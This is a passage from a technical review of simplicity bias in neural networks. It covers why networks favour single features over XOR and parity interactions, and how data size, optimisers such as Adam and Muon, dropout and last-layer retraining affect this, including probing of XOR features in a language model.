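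The networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump. They differ because each candidate rule in the theory uses a separate set of features, so the theory cannot represent a network that combines features from different sets.

These results are also evidence that competition does not strongly suppress the harder feature, at least in this one small type of network. Marty and colleagues measured how hard each feature was to learn by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative. Strong suppression would have made networks switch to the harder feature much later than these measurements predict, which did not happen.

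The second scenario also shows that using the interaction isn't always desirable. The rule that combines colour and pattern classifies data like the training data perfectly, but it fails on pictures from a new environment, where the digit's shape would still work. A smaller training set kept the networks relying on shape, the more robust feature.

### Too little data, or too little computation

The account predicts a network's behaviour well, but it doesn't show that the network makes the best use of its data. If a network is slow to learn XORs, prequential coding assigns them a long code length, so neglecting them looks optimal by definition.

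The example of four bits out of thirty showed that parities are hard to learn because the relevant bits are hard to find, not because the data contain too little information. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that when some labels are wrong, every method of finding k bits among n needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved that gradient training has to make up for this difficulty with some mixture of more data, a larger network, more training steps and luck. They also trained two-layer networks about 200,000 times, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons and training sets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks learned the same parities from fewer examples, probably because they were more likely to contain a neuron whose starting weights suited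 the task. The same training set can therefore be too small for a narrow network but large enough for a wide one.

### Competing parities on larger training sets

Paren tested what happens to competing interactions as the training set grows, comparing transformers with plain fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). Each block carries the parity of half its bits, so an 8-bit feature is a parity of four bits and a 2-bit feature depends on one bit.

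In one experiment, the first feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, and the second had between 6 and 12 bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. Whenever the more predictive feature was wrong, the other was wrong too, so combining them gave no advantage. With at least 80,000 training examples, both the transformers and the MLPs used the more predictive feature in every case. The transformers trained for more steps on larger training sets, while the MLPs always trained for 10,000 steps.

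The statistical defence predicts this shift, but it comes very late. A 12-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.9 would save 0.141 bits per label compared with the 8-bit one. Specifying the right half of its block takes only 3.7 bits more, so the total saving would exceed those extra bits after 27 examples.

Paren's next experiment combined five weak features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, with one strong feature that was always right. He trained each network for 100,000 steps. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time.

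| Size of each weak feature | What each weak feature depends on | Strong feature at 8,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 bits | One bit | Both networks failed from 14 bits |
| 4 bits | XOR of two bits | Both networks struggled from 10 bits |
| 6 bits | Parity of three bits | Both networks struggled from 10 bits |

First-order associations compete with a higher-order interaction only in the first row, where the networks also learned the largest strong features, up to 12 bits. The last two rows were probably harder because Paren's larger weak features add more irrelevant bits for the network to search through. Five 2-bit features add 10 bits to the input, and five 6-bit features add 30. The result therefore need not contradict the finding of Qiu and colleagues that simpler competitors cause longer delays, especially since a competitor with a predictivity of 0.6 causes little delay in their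 experiments.

The networks fitted about 99.9% of the examples, so when they missed the strong feature, they must have memorised many labels. Paren concludes that they didn't have enough data, which is true of these networks, but the data did contain enough information to identify the strong feature. Even the best use of the five weak features leaves 0.866 bits of uncertainty per label, or about 6,900 bits over 8,000 examples. Specifying the five relevant bits of a 10-bit strong feature, among 40 input bits in all, takes only 19 bits.

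Paren also built a harder task from five features of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits, with predictivities rising from 0.6 to 1. He arranged the errors so that only the 12-bit feature could classify every example correctly. No network came close to 100% accuracy on new data. With 8,000 examples, the best transformer reached nearly 78%, well ahead of any MLP, because almost all the MLPs overfitted. With more data, the MLPs overtook the transformers.

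### When more data makes things worse

If a shortage of data were the only problem, unlimited data would solve it. Paren repeated the experiment with five weak features and one strong one, drawing fresh examples at every step. The MLPs improved in every case, but the transformers often did worse than they had with 8,000 examples.

His experiments with a single, perfectly predictive feature show why. The table gives a transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit feature, first with 10,000 training steps regardless of training set size, then with steps proportional to that size.

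| Training examples | Training / test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training / test accuracy, proportional steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| Unlimited | 50% / 50% | Not tested |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised its training set and learned almost nothing general. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it couldn't fit the training set. When it trained on the 80,000 examples for 100,000 steps, it learned the feature perfectly. The second run therefore failed because training was slow, and having more data made it slower.

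Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Less Data, Faster Training* by training networks on a parity of six bits among 20, using the whole training set at every step. A network trained on 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs needed more than 2,000. They trace the effect to accidental patterns in small samples, which make some layers grow faster and so speed up learning in others. Training first on a small set with random labels gave a similar speedup, and adjusting the layers' starting weights or learning rates largely removed the advantage of small data sets.

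Paren found that a transformer could also benefit from starting with fewer examples. With 80,000 examples and a fixed number of steps, his best schedule used a tenth of the examples for most of training and then switched to the full set.

His comparison between the two architectures is less certain than the effect of data within each. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and the two used different learning rates and regularisation. On single noisy features, the transformers did better with wrong labels, and the MLPs with large blocks of bits.

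### Which failures limited data can excuse

A small sample is reason enough for a network not to use a weak interaction. With 100 inputs and 300 examples, no method can reliably identify an XOR with a predictivity of 0.6 without other information that points to that pair of inputs.

Limited data is a weaker justification for the simple feature in Hermann and Lampinen's task, where networks trained on 256 examples relied more on a linear feature with a predictivity of 0.8 than on an XOR with a predictivity of 0.9. Encoding the 256 labels takes 65 fewer bits with the XOR than with the linear feature, and identifying the right pair out of 32 inputs takes only 9 bits. The data therefore support the XOR, and a better learner would have used it, but this network may well need more than 65 bits to learn it.

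The noisy slab task is similar but has a much larger training set. Shah and colleagues' networks lost about five points of accuracy on it by ignoring the slabs. The linear coordinate is uninformative on a tenth of the examples, so using a slab would save about 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. Ignoring the slabs is optimal by Marty and colleagues' measure if a network trained only on slabs has to guess for much more than its first 4,000 examples, but it is a failure even by that measure if the network learns them sooner.

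Limited data can't explain failures in networks that keep receiving new training examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network received 5,000 new examples at every step and still learned the shortcut long before the XOR. In the task with five weak features, Paren's transformers often did worse with up to 25.6 million fresh examples than with 8,000, while MLPs given the same supply improved. That difference must come from the networks and how he trained them.

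## The view that the bias comes from the architecture and the optimiser

On this view, a network's bias towards simple features comes from the choice of architecture, activation function, optimiser and regulariser, so changing one of them should change how much the network uses an XOR. With unlimited fresh data, Paren's MLPs kept improving while his transformers often got worse, so the design of a network does affect how well it uses interactions.

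### Measuring complexity by sensitivity

Researchers who compare architectures often measure the complexity of a function by its sensitivity, which is how often flipping one input bit changes the output. For a given input, count the bits that would change the output if flipped. The average of this count over all inputs is the average sensitivity, which runs from 0 for a constant function to n for the parity of all n bits. In terms of the Fourier expansion, it equals

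Σ |S|·f̂(S)²,

the average order of the function's terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. An XOR has a single term of order two, so its average sensitivity is 2. The majority of three bits has three first-order terms and one third-order term, all with a squared coefficient of ¼, which gives 1.5.

The table compares five rules on inputs of 21 bits.

| Rule | Average sensitivity | Inputs on which no single flip changes the output |
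| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of one bit | 1 | None |
| XOR of two bits | 2 | None |
| Majority of all 21 bits | 3.7 | 66% |
| Typical random rule | 10.5 | About one in two million |
| Parity of all 21 bits | 21 | None |

A function's sensitivity differs from the order of its interactions. The majority of 21 bits is more sensitive than a two-bit XOR, yet each bit correlates with the majority and a perceptron can compute it. A bias towards low sensitivity strongly disfavours the parity of many bits but only slightly favours a single bit over a two-bit XOR.

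### Transformers and LSTMs

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. They first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks with random weights, mostly on strings of 20 bits. If all Boolean functions were equally likely, nearly every network would have about half the maximum sensitivity. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs were more sensitive, but still less so than random functions. With the smaller starting weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, and transformers were again less sensitive than LSTMs.

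This matters for trained networks if training tends to find the functions that random weights produce most often. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that it roughly does, for several architectures and data sets. They also trained both kinds of network on 1,000 randomly labelled 40-bit strings until the networks fitted every label. Both kinds became more sensitive during training, but the transformers ended up much less sensitive than the other networks.

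A bias towards low sensitivity favours a single bit over an XOR, but it also favours an XOR over memorisation, so it can help a network learn an interaction. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, transformers almost perfectly learned rules that depend on only a few bits, while LSTMs memorised the errors and did poorly on new data. A parity of four bits among 40 has a tenth of the maximum sensitivity, so it is simple compared with a function that fits the noise.

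### Learning from inputs with flipped bits

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied errors in the inputs instead of the labels. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped each bit with probability p, and trained the network on the noisy copy. They then tested whether the network had learned the rule for clean strings.

Such errors weaken interactions more than single inputs. The parity of k bits in the damaged string matches the label with probability

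½·(1 + (1 − 2p)^k).

When 10% of bits are wrong, a single bit is correct 90% of the time, an XOR of two bits 82% and a parity of four bits 70%. Measurement errors can therefore make an XOR a worse predictor than a single input, even if the XOR would predict the label perfectly without them, and a network that relies on the single input may predict more accurately.

Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are still the best rules for the damaged strings, and transformers learned both. On three majority tasks with 2,000 training examples, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest error rates. On the parity of four bits out of 20, both kinds of network could learn from clean inputs, but only transformers learned from damaged ones.

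Peters and colleagues then tested 3,200 random functions that depend on a few of ten bits. The transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on damaged strings but failed on clean ones. For most of these functions, the best rule for damaged strings is less sensitive than the true rule. These results don't show that simplicity bias caused the failures, because the simpler rule was also more accurate on the training distribution.

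To separate the two explanations, they looked for a function whose simpler rival has almost no advantage in accuracy. In the one they chose, the label is true when exactly three or four of eight bits are true, and 20% of the bits are wrong. We can calculate how often the label is true for each number of true bits in the damaged string:

| True bits in the damaged string | Chance that the label is true | True rule's answer | Simpler rule's answer |
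| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | False | False |
| 2 | 52% | False | True |
| 3 | 64% | True | True |
| 4 | 59% | True | True |
| 5 | 42% | False | False |

The two rules differ only when two bits are true. On damaged strings, the simpler rule is right 62.4% of the time and the true rule 62.0%, but on clean strings the simpler rule is right only 89% of the time. The true rule has an average sensitivity of 3.5, compared with about 2.6 for the simpler one. Transformers moved towards the simpler rule. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training data.

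Transformers learned the true rule when a term based on the network's sensitivity was added to the loss. As the experiment is described, this term is −λ times the sensitivity, so it penalises low sensitivity. It can favour the true rule because that rule's extra sensitivity lowers the loss, and this reduction only has to outweigh the effect of a very small drop in accuracy on the damaged strings. The paper's abstract instead calls the term a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, which would push the network further towards the simpler rule.

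The transformers learned the true rule when Peters and colleagues counteracted the bias, which is good evidence that the bias was the cause. But the fix worked only for a narrow range of λ, and choosing λ in practice would require some idea of how sensitive the true rule is. The fix failed when the task was the majority of four bits among 30 and 32% of the bits were wrong, where the simpler rule was much more accurate on damaged strings. The two rules also use the same bits, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the shortcut used a separate input.

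### Why random transformers compute insensitive functions

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the space of possible weights produces each kind of function. In a transformer, attention averages information over all positions, so flipping one of N bits usually changes the output by only about 1/N. Layer normalisation, which divides a layer's activations by their spread, can amplify a small change if the spread is close to zero, but few weight settings make it that small.

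They proved that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs on which no single flip changes the output, once the input length N is large enough. Here D is the width of the network and L is its number of layers. For a width of 64 and two layers, this is about N^10.75. The proof assumes that the network's output must clear a fixed threshold to count as an answer, and that layer normalisation has no safety constant in its denominator. With such a constant, no fixed transformer can compute a non-constant function with the required margin on arbitrarily long inputs.

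The parity of all bits has no insensitive inputs, so it occupies zero volume in the space of weights. An XOR of two bits, or even a single bit, also has no insensitive inputs, so the theorem excludes them too. Majority has exponentially many insensitive inputs, so the theorem does not exclude it. Kövér and colleagues found that trained transformers learned majority and the value of the first bit at moderate lengths, but not full parity. Their result helps explain why full parity is difficult to learn, but not why a network would learn a single bit rather than an XOR.

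### Changing the activation function

In 2024, Teney and colleagues found that ReLU neurons are critical to the simplicity bias of typical networks. Researchers have found the same bias in untrained networks, so gradient descent can't be its only source. Teney and colleagues then built on their finding by searching for better activation functions, representing each one as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

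The best activation function depended on how Teney and colleagues posed the task, even with the same images. When the network chose among ten digit classes, the search arrived at smooth variants of ReLU. When it had to output the digit's value as a number, irregular functions gave clearly better accuracy. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. More complex networks were more accurate on the numerical task, but there was no such relationship for classification.

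On the tabular data sets, where the new functions closed the gap with decision trees, the best level of complexity varied by data set. On images with shortcuts, different activation functions led networks to use different features. Activation functions can therefore change the preference, but these experiments don't identify one function that is best for every task.

### Adam and SGD

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for large language models, moves it by about

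−η·m/√v,

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square and η is the learning rate. A weight with a small but consistent gradient can then move as fast as one with a large gradient.

Adam's scaling of the gradients should help the network learn the XOR in LaBonte and Muthukumar's task. At the start, with 100 bits and a minority share of 10%, the gradient on each of the XOR's two weights is about 7% of the gradient on the shortcut's weight. By a rough estimate, Adam would move the XOR weights at over 90% of the shortcut's speed with batches of 5,000 examples. With batches of 64, random variation between batches is larger than the XOR's gradient, and the figure falls to about 30%. Adam also compensates for the shrinking gradients that suppress the XOR later in training. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, m and √v eventually shrink by the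 same factor, so the step stays the same. These are estimates for the two-layer theory, not experimental results.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks in *The Rich and the Simple*. Their negative examples form one cluster on the left, and their positive examples form two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent. Gradient descent turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis and learns the straight line. A simplified Adam that follows only the sign of each gradient spreads the neurons over three directions and learns a bent boundary. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss. In experiments with limited data and the logistic loss, Adam was more accurate on this task by less than one percentage point.

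The gains were larger when a simple feature competed with a harder one. Vasudeva and colleagues tested several such tasks, including these three:

- In the first, a coloured patch in the corner of each picture indicated the digit's class, and the test swapped the colours.
- The second was the digit-and-photograph task, with digits that were right 95% of the time.
- The third adapted Qiu and colleagues' Boolean task, with a staircase of eight bits as the core feature and a single bit that matched the label on 90% of examples as the simple one.

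| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch: accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Photographs: accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Photographs: the same, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Boolean: test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Boolean: readout's correlation with the core feature | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Boolean: readout's correlation with the simple feature | 0.78 | 0.36 |

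In the second task, the digit and the photograph disagree in the worst group. Adam raised accuracy on this group substantially, but only to 14%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks trained with Adam still relied heavily on the digit. This result is therefore easier to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' slab tests, in which networks still relied on the linear coordinate after a switch to Adam. Adam seems to weaken the bias on some tasks without removing it.

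The Boolean task comes closest to an XOR beside a linear feature, but its eight-bit staircase has lower-order terms that lead up to the interactions. The staircase's first bit alone matches its output about 64% of the time, whereas neither bit of a balanced XOR matches the output more than 50% of the time. Adam's success on the staircase therefore doesn't show that it would do as well on a pure XOR.

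### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, evens out the updates further. It treats the gradient for each weight matrix as a sum of separate directions with different strengths, and gives them all roughly the same strength before updating the weights.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared Muon with SGD. In two-layer linear networks, theory predicts that gradient descent learns the strongest direction first and then the others one at a time, while a simplified Muon learns all of them at once. This theory doesn't directly cover XOR, which a linear network can't represent. Muon can strengthen a weak direction only if it is already present in the gradient, and in a ReLU network the XOR's direction is weak at first and easily lost in noise.

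In their main test, Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to images of handwritten digits, so that both the pixel's position and the digit's shape predicted the label. When the pixel was fairly dim, SGD relied mostly on the shape, while Muon picked up the pixel early and eventually relied on it more. As a result, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD favoured it over the shape, and Muon did better because it also learned the shape.

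The experiment fits the earlier finding that networks favour more available features. SGD concentrates on whichever feature is strongest in the gradient, which helps only if that feature is also the reliable one. Muon depends less on which feature is strongest, but it helps weak unreliable features as much as weak reliable ones.

### Dropout weakens interactions

Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or neurons during training, discourages networks from learning interactions. An interaction is visible only when all of its inputs are present. If each input is dropped with probability p, an interaction of k inputs is visible with probability (1 − p)^k. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, proved that dropout multiplies the interaction's average signal by this probability.

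| Dropout rate | One input | Two inputs | Three inputs | Four inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

Flipping input bits weakens an interaction as much as dropping twice as many, so flipping 10% has the same effect as dropping 20%. More data doesn't remove the effect, because dropout changes the examples. Dropout on hidden neurons works similarly, except that k is the number of neurons that have to act together.

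For example, without dropout, a single bit with a predictivity of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and an XOR with a predictivity of 0.9 has a correlation of 0.8. Input dropout at rate p multiplies the first correlation by 1 − p and the second by (1 − p)², so the XOR's correlation is weaker than the single bit's when the dropout rate exceeds 25%.

A bias against interactions can be useful when the apparent interactions are only chance patterns. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 inputs and purely random targets. Without dropout, the networks learned many false interactions. Dropout reduced all the false effects, and the higher-order ones most. Strong weight decay did the same to a modest degree, but too much of it made the networks learn only constant functions.

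The best dropout rate should therefore be lower when the real interactions are important. On a bicycle-rental data set that contains real interactions, the best rate was zero. Lengerich and colleagues also added an artificial class to a text data set. This class was the correct label when k extra inputs all exceeded 0.5. They report best rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 for k of one, two and three. But for two and three inputs, accuracy varied by only about two points across all rates up to 0.5, so these results are weak evidence for particular rates. The artificial rule also has first-order associations, since each extra input is informative by itself.

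Dropout makes interactions harder to learn, but removing it doesn't stop a network from learning the simple feature first. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained their network without dropout, and it still learned the shortcut first.

### Whether the preference disappears or only moves

A small change to the two-layer network can reverse the preference completely. Suppose each neuron squares its weighted sum instead of applying ReLU. Two neurons then compute the XOR exactly:

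¼·[(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)²] = −x₁x₂.

Flipping every input bit leaves all the squares unchanged, so the network's output stays the same. A single bit changes sign under that flip, so the network can't compute it, even if that bit predicts the label well. This network relies on the XOR only because it can't use the simple feature.

Adding a linear term to the activation function lets the network use both the single bit and the XOR, but it also restores the single bit's early advantage in training. The network's design can shift the balance between the two features, though a network that can represent both won't necessarily learn them equally well.

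Dragutinović and colleagues found that weakening the simplicity bias can also harm other kinds of learning. In one task, seven input formats and seven output formats all expressed the same four-item mapping, and training covered 14 of the 49 combinations. A linear network trained with SGD learned the shared mapping and applied it to the other 35. With the simplified Muon, the network fitted the training combinations equally well but memorised them separately and failed on the rest.

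The same problem appeared in a two-layer transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved forward by one, two or three, or backward by one or three. The transformer trained with SGD could count backward by two almost as well as forward by two, but the one trained with Muon counted backward by two poorly. Changing the order of the training data didn't help Muon, but making it learn the weights in a set order did. The sequential learning that delays an XOR can therefore also help a network find a rule shared by several tasks.

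The drawbacks are not always visible on the task at hand. Adam improved test accuracy on the Boolean task, and Teney and colleagues' activation functions improved accuracy on ordinary tabular data, with some benefit carrying over to related tasks. These gains are evidence against the idea that every network must neglect harder features to the same degree. But the activation functions were fitted to particular kinds of data, and Vasudeva and colleagues note that SGD's simplicity bias can improve accuracy on data like the training set. The evidence supports choosing a design to suit the task much more strongly than it supports a general fix that would make networks use an XOR beside a linear feature without harming other learning.

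## Whether the unused interaction is still present inside the network

A network may compute an interaction without using it in its output. If so, a new readout fitted to the network's activations can recover the interaction without changing the earlier layers. If the network never learned the interaction, only different training will help. This is the first point on which the views differ. If training suppresses the XOR, every neuron's XOR component should stay small, whereas if the network only learns the XOR late, some neurons may carry it before it controls the output.

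### Retraining only the last layer

The best-known evidence that ignored features are present comes from image networks. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training pictures of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background normally matches the bird in 95% of the pictures. The researchers trained networks with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested each network on pictures with backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst-classified group.

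| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds classified the birds well when the background was removed. Its output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. So the network was using the bird, but the background had more influence on its output. However, these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have been able to recognise birds before they were trained on this data set.

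Kirichenko and colleagues used this finding to develop a method that replaces the network's last layer with a logistic regression, with a penalty that drives many of its weights to zero. They fit the regression to the activations below that layer, using a small data set in which every combination of label and simple feature is equally common. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair.

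Refitting only the last layer doesn't always work as well as training the whole network. When an object's shape and texture matched different classes, a standard ImageNet network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the network's last layer on pictures with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### How much a readout can recover from the wrong network

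Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder image, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The lower image always determined the correct label, and the top digit matched that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures. When the digit always matched, the network got every picture in the worst group wrong. When it matched 95% or 99% of the time, a readout classified the lower image almost as accurately as a network trained on the lower images alone.

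The most informative part of this experiment is a control in the paper's appendix. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits only, then fitted a readout to its activations on the complete pictures. Although nothing in its training required the network to learn about the lower images, the readout identified them with 92.5% accuracy when they were digits, 92.1% when they were clothes and 61.4% when they were vehicles.

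When the top digit was always right in training, only the network trained with 7s and 9s clearly beat this control, by 99% to 92%. For clothes and vehicles, networks trained on complete pictures did about as well as the control, so the readout gives no evidence that they had learned about the lower image, even though it could recover the clothes with high accuracy. When 1% of the pictures were counterexamples, the networks beat the control in all three versions, which fits the earlier finding that counterexamples keep some gradient towards the harder feature.

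### Why a new last layer can be enough

Qiu and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on parities and staircases, which contain a controlled interaction that these image tasks lack. Retraining consistently made the network's answers follow the core feature more closely, and the gain was largest early in training. At that stage, the neurons already carried more of the core feature than the network's answers showed.

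For a ten-bit parity, random features are an unlikely explanation. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten bits out of 20, and the corresponding parities are all uncorrelated with one another. If we add up the fraction of each parity's variance that linear readouts of 100 neurons can explain, the total can't exceed 100. Random weights don't favour any parity over another, so on average the readouts explain at most 0.05% of each parity's variance. A two-bit XOR is much easier to recover by accident, because there are only 190 pairs.

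Retraining works in these networks because separate groups of neurons carry the two features. Qiu and colleagues found that the new last layer gave the simple feature's neurons much less weight relative to the core feature's neurons. According to the earlier loss calculation, this happens because the simple feature's best margin is zero on balanced data, so its neurons no longer help.

Raising the share of minority examples (the counterexamples to the simple feature) from 1% to 10% roughly halves that feature's best margin. Qiu and colleagues likewise report that the first few minority examples bring the largest improvement.

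The method works less well when one neuron responds to both features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant case does. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%.

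The researchers then mapped which parts of a picture activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch, but to the patch in pictures that had one. The last layer can change how much weight such a neuron gets, but it can't remove the patch's effect on the neuron's response. The researchers acknowledge that such maps can be inaccurate. A similar problem could arise with XOR if a neuron has small weights on the XOR's two bits and a much larger weight on the shortcut.

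### Forcing a network to use the other feature

A network can learn to use the CIFAR half of the digit-and-photograph pictures even when the digit always gives the right answer. Yunis demonstrates this in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* with a method that works in rounds:

1. Train a four-layer network until it converges, typically for 2,000 epochs.
2. Split each weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by strength, and record the three strongest on the input side.
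3. Start again from new random weights. At every step, remove the part of the gradient and the weights that lies along any recorded direction.
4. Add three more directions per matrix after each round, and repeat.

In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were recognisable digit detectors. Swapping the digits between classes raised the error to nearly 100%, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In late rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error above 70%, while swapping the digits left it near the ordinary test error, which had risen because the photographs are harder to classify.

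The method shows that the network can learn the photographs, but not that it had already learned them in the first round. Each round discards the old weights and blocks more of the directions that detect digits, until the photograph is the most useful feature left. In this respect, the result is closer to training without the digit than to retraining the last layer.

Yunis also fitted readouts to the middle layers. They identified the vehicle with 65.1% accuracy in five early-round networks and 69.3% in five late-round ones. The second figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, so the evidence that the late-round networks have a richer representation is weak, but the change in what the networks use is much clearer.

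The method relies on the separate directions in the weight matrices. When Yunis instead flattened each gradient into a single vector and blocked directions in that space, the network still did not use the photographs. Switching to the Muon optimizer didn't help either. On larger image networks, the method was no better than training several networks from different random starts, with readout accuracies of 30.4% and 29.8% on a new task. Yunis suspects that the later networks learned the same features in a rearranged form.

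### Features that a network computes but barely shows

A feature can be hard to see in the activations even when the network computes it perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained in networks that output both a single bit and a four-bit parity. They predicted each neuron's activation from the feature's value and computed the share of the total variance that the predictions captured on new data.

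In the main example, the easy feature explained 70% of the variance and the hard one explained 5%. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while the network was learning the parity.

Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the parity first, the gap narrowed, but the single bit still dominated. The network might also encode parts of the parity, such as particular combinations of its four bits, so they counted the variance explained by all 16 combinations. This closed the gap when the network learned the parity first, but not when it learned both features together. The easy feature's advantage therefore seems to come from both the order of learning and the many ways a network can encode a parity.

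The parity's 5% was enough for the network to use. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about the parity, without changing its answer about the single bit, by shifting the activations along the direction that encodes the parity. Flipping the answer about the parity took a smaller shift than flipping the answer about the single bit.

Researchers and later layers can still miss a feature that accounts for little of the variance in the activations. When only the two strongest components of the activations were kept, the network predicted the easy feature, a single bit, perfectly but predicted the parity only at chance. It needed at least four components to predict the parity better than chance. A plot of the two strongest components would therefore suggest that the network had learned only the easy feature.

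A feature's variance also affects how readily a new readout uses it. If one feature has 14 times the variance of another, its two values are √14, or about 3.7, times as far apart. A readout needs weights 3.7 times as large to get the same margin from the lower-variance feature, so a penalty on squared weights is 14 times as large. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers strongly preferred the easy one.

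The pattern has exceptions. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, fully trained networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. In one task, image networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first.

### XORs that a language model has no obvious use for

In language models, by contrast, readouts recover interactions that the models don't seem to need. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a language model that linearly encodes two features often encodes their XOR as well. Marks (2024) tried to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* but ended up agreeing with Shah.

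Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 language model, about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", half of them negated and each beginning with "Alice:" or "Bob:". There is no obvious reason for the model to compute the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not". Marks recorded the 5,120 activations in the model's 14th layer at each statement's final full stop, fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the statements and tested it on the rest.

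The readout recovered the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly. A rule that combines the two features linearly can reach at most 75% accuracy, so the activations must contain something beyond those two features. Marks got similar results when random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". The effect may not occur in every model. In preliminary results from another model, a commenter recovered the two separate features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%.

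This seems to conflict with the fact that readouts often work on new kinds of data. Suppose we fit a readout for feature a on statements in which feature b is always false. On those statements, a and the XOR of a and b are identical, so the readout will use both. When b is true, the XOR is the opposite of a. If the model encoded a and the XOR equally strongly, their contributions would cancel and the readout would do no better than chance.

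Shah replied that the model probably encodes basic features more strongly than their XORs. A simple calculation supports him. If the two values of a are r times as far apart as those of the XOR, and the directions are perpendicular, a maximum-margin readout keeps

(r² − 1)/(r² + 1)

of its margin when b changes. This is zero for r = 1 but 60% for r = 2. At the variance ratio of 14 in Lampinen and colleagues' example, it would be 87%. Marks's own plots point the same way. The two basic features appeared in the first and third strongest components of the activations, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

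### How an XOR becomes decodable by accident

An XOR becomes decodable whenever one feature slightly changes how the network encodes another. With a and b written as ±1, the average activations for the four combinations can always be written as

h(a, b) = c + a·u + b·w + ab·δ,

where c, u, w and δ are lists of numbers, one for each neuron. If δ is zero, the four averages form a parallelogram and no linear readout can separate the XOR. If δ points outside the plane of u and w, a readout along the remaining direction recovers the XOR, provided that the noise is small enough. One commenter suggested that features competing for the same parts of a language model would produce such a δ.

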